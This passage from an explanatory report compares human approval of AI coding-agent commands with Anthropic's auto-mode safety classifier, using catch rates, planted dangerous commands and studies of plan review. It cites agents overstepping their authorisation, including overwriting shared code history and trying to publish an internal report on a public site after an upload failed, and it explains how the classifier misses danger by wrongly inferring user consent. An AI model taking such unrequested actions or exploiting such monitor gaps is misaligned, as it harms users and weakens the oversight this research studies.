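The testers' main handicap was working on a project that wasn't theirs. A programmer at work knows which branches her colleagues still need and what she meant by "clean up", but the testers had little of this knowledge. They also had none of their own work at risk. The 13.6% they caught may therefore understate what a developer would catch on her own code, though the 97% approval rate in ordinary use doesn't suggest that developers pay close attention.

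Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether some people are reliably good at catching dangerous commands. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and because their text had been swapped in, they may have had little to do with the task. An agent's real mistakes tend to look like reasonable work taken a step too far. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions of this kind, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

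In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. The person who typed the request knows what it covered. Some of the 52 cases were collected only because an employee had refused the action, so people had caught at least a few dangerous actions of the kind the classifier sometimes allows.

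Anthropic did not measure how often the testers refused safe commands (their false-override rate). Refusing one prompt in seven at random would have matched the testers' catch rate. Users reject 3% of prompts, so if almost all commands are safe, people can't be wrongly refusing much more than 3% of the safe ones. Other studies measured both catch rates and false-override rates, but on different tasks.

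| Who checked | Dangerous or unauthorised actions stopped | Acceptable actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, planted commands | 89% | Not measured on this task |
| Auto mode, real actions, March | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of harmless ones |
| Claude Code's classifier, Yang and colleagues | 46% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| People, conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues | 45% | 8.3% |
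| People, consequences shown, Hossain and colleagues | 76% | 14.2% |
| People approving every action, Yan | 60% | 5.9% |

Approvers did much better in the two independent studies than in Anthropic's. Half the requests in one study and seven of 18 in the other were unacceptable, so participants had reason to expect them. The requests were also in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command in a long run of good ones and didn't know it was coming, which is closer to real work. Yan's higher figure also depends on the action. Among people asked to approve every action, only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might have welcomed, but 79% refused a public post about their travels.

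The classifier's results vary just as widely. Yang and colleagues tested three agents on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear, and 132 of the agents' 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that nobody had stated. When they added a sentence saying which items the agent could touch, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% (the run in which it approved 16 of the 24) to 8%, and its false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The samples are small, but this is a good argument for having people state limits in advance, because a person's judgement helped most here when it was explicit, even though a model applied it.

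Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional then, not randomly assigned, and the people who chose it may have worked more carefully or on different projects. The figures also leave out every session that wasn't flagged, and a model graded the harm. The comparison therefore adds only modest support to the experiment's result.

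The company had an interest in a good result, but it also published some unflattering numbers, including the 17%, and hired outside firms to attack auto mode. Those firms tested versions of the software against each other or against a competitor's, so their results don't show how the classifier compares with people.

### Plans and single actions

Users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes down what it intends to do. In an ordinary session, it can't edit the code until the user approves. The user can accept the plan, edit it, or send it back with comments.

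There are good reasons to think that people oversee plans better than individual commands. The user sees a plan once, in ordinary language, while her attention is on the task, and she can compare its purpose with her own. Permission prompts repeatedly interrupt her with requests to approve a line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that most agent products still use these prompts, although a few let users comment on plans.

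But 39% is an override rate, and nobody has published how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many of the accepted ones were good. Users often reject a plan because they want the software designed differently, which may have nothing to do with danger. They also choose plan mode, presumably for work they care about. The contrast shows that people engage with plans, but finding out whether they catch more of the harmful ones would take a test like Anthropic's, with dangerous steps planted in plans.

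Even a careful reader of plans would miss problems that arise later. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public website, but auto mode stopped it. No plan would have mentioned the public site, because the agent turned to it only after the upload failed. Both checks are useful, since reading the plan can catch a wrong goal and checking each command can catch a wrong step towards a good one.

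Deciding early doesn't guarantee better decisions, either. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and they later approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps having rules in place made them feel protected, though the study can't show this. A plan may be easier to judge than these rules because it describes a particular job.

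### Safer, but still not human oversight

For clearly dangerous commands in a long series of routine ones, the classifier is much safer than the approval it replaced. The limits are unlikely to account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points. Even if tripled, the testers' catch rate would be less than half of the classifier's. For subtle cases, where the danger depends on what the user meant, it is unclear from the evidence which is better, and Anthropic's advice reflects this. In March it wrote that for someone who carefully checks every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

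Some users already save their attention for a few actions, as AWS proposed. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when a session touches live systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews a colleague's code.

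The classifier is still not human oversight. Anthropic's engineers accurately call it "a substitute for a human approver". When it blocked the 800 commands that testers had approved, no person noticed the danger or decided to stop them. A high catch rate doesn't change that, because greater accuracy doesn't make a classifier more human. The testers did have the power to refuse, but 910 of them approved a dangerous command, so having a person review every action gave very little protection.

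In auto mode, people can still oversee the agent by forbidding a command outright, requiring a prompt for every push to the server, or interrupting a session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have gone from being a gate to being a switch. A switch works only if someone is watching, but the Nuro engineer also described an agent that worked from ten at night until five in the morning. When a script runs the agent and there is nobody to ask, repeated blocks don't bring in a person. The blocked action doesn't run, and the agent keeps working.

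A company that wanted to count auto mode as part of its human oversight would have to rely on these arrangements and test them. It could start with the prompt after three blocks in a row, which asks a person to decide on an action that a fairly accurate check has just refused. Anthropic's figures don't show how often users say no to this prompt.
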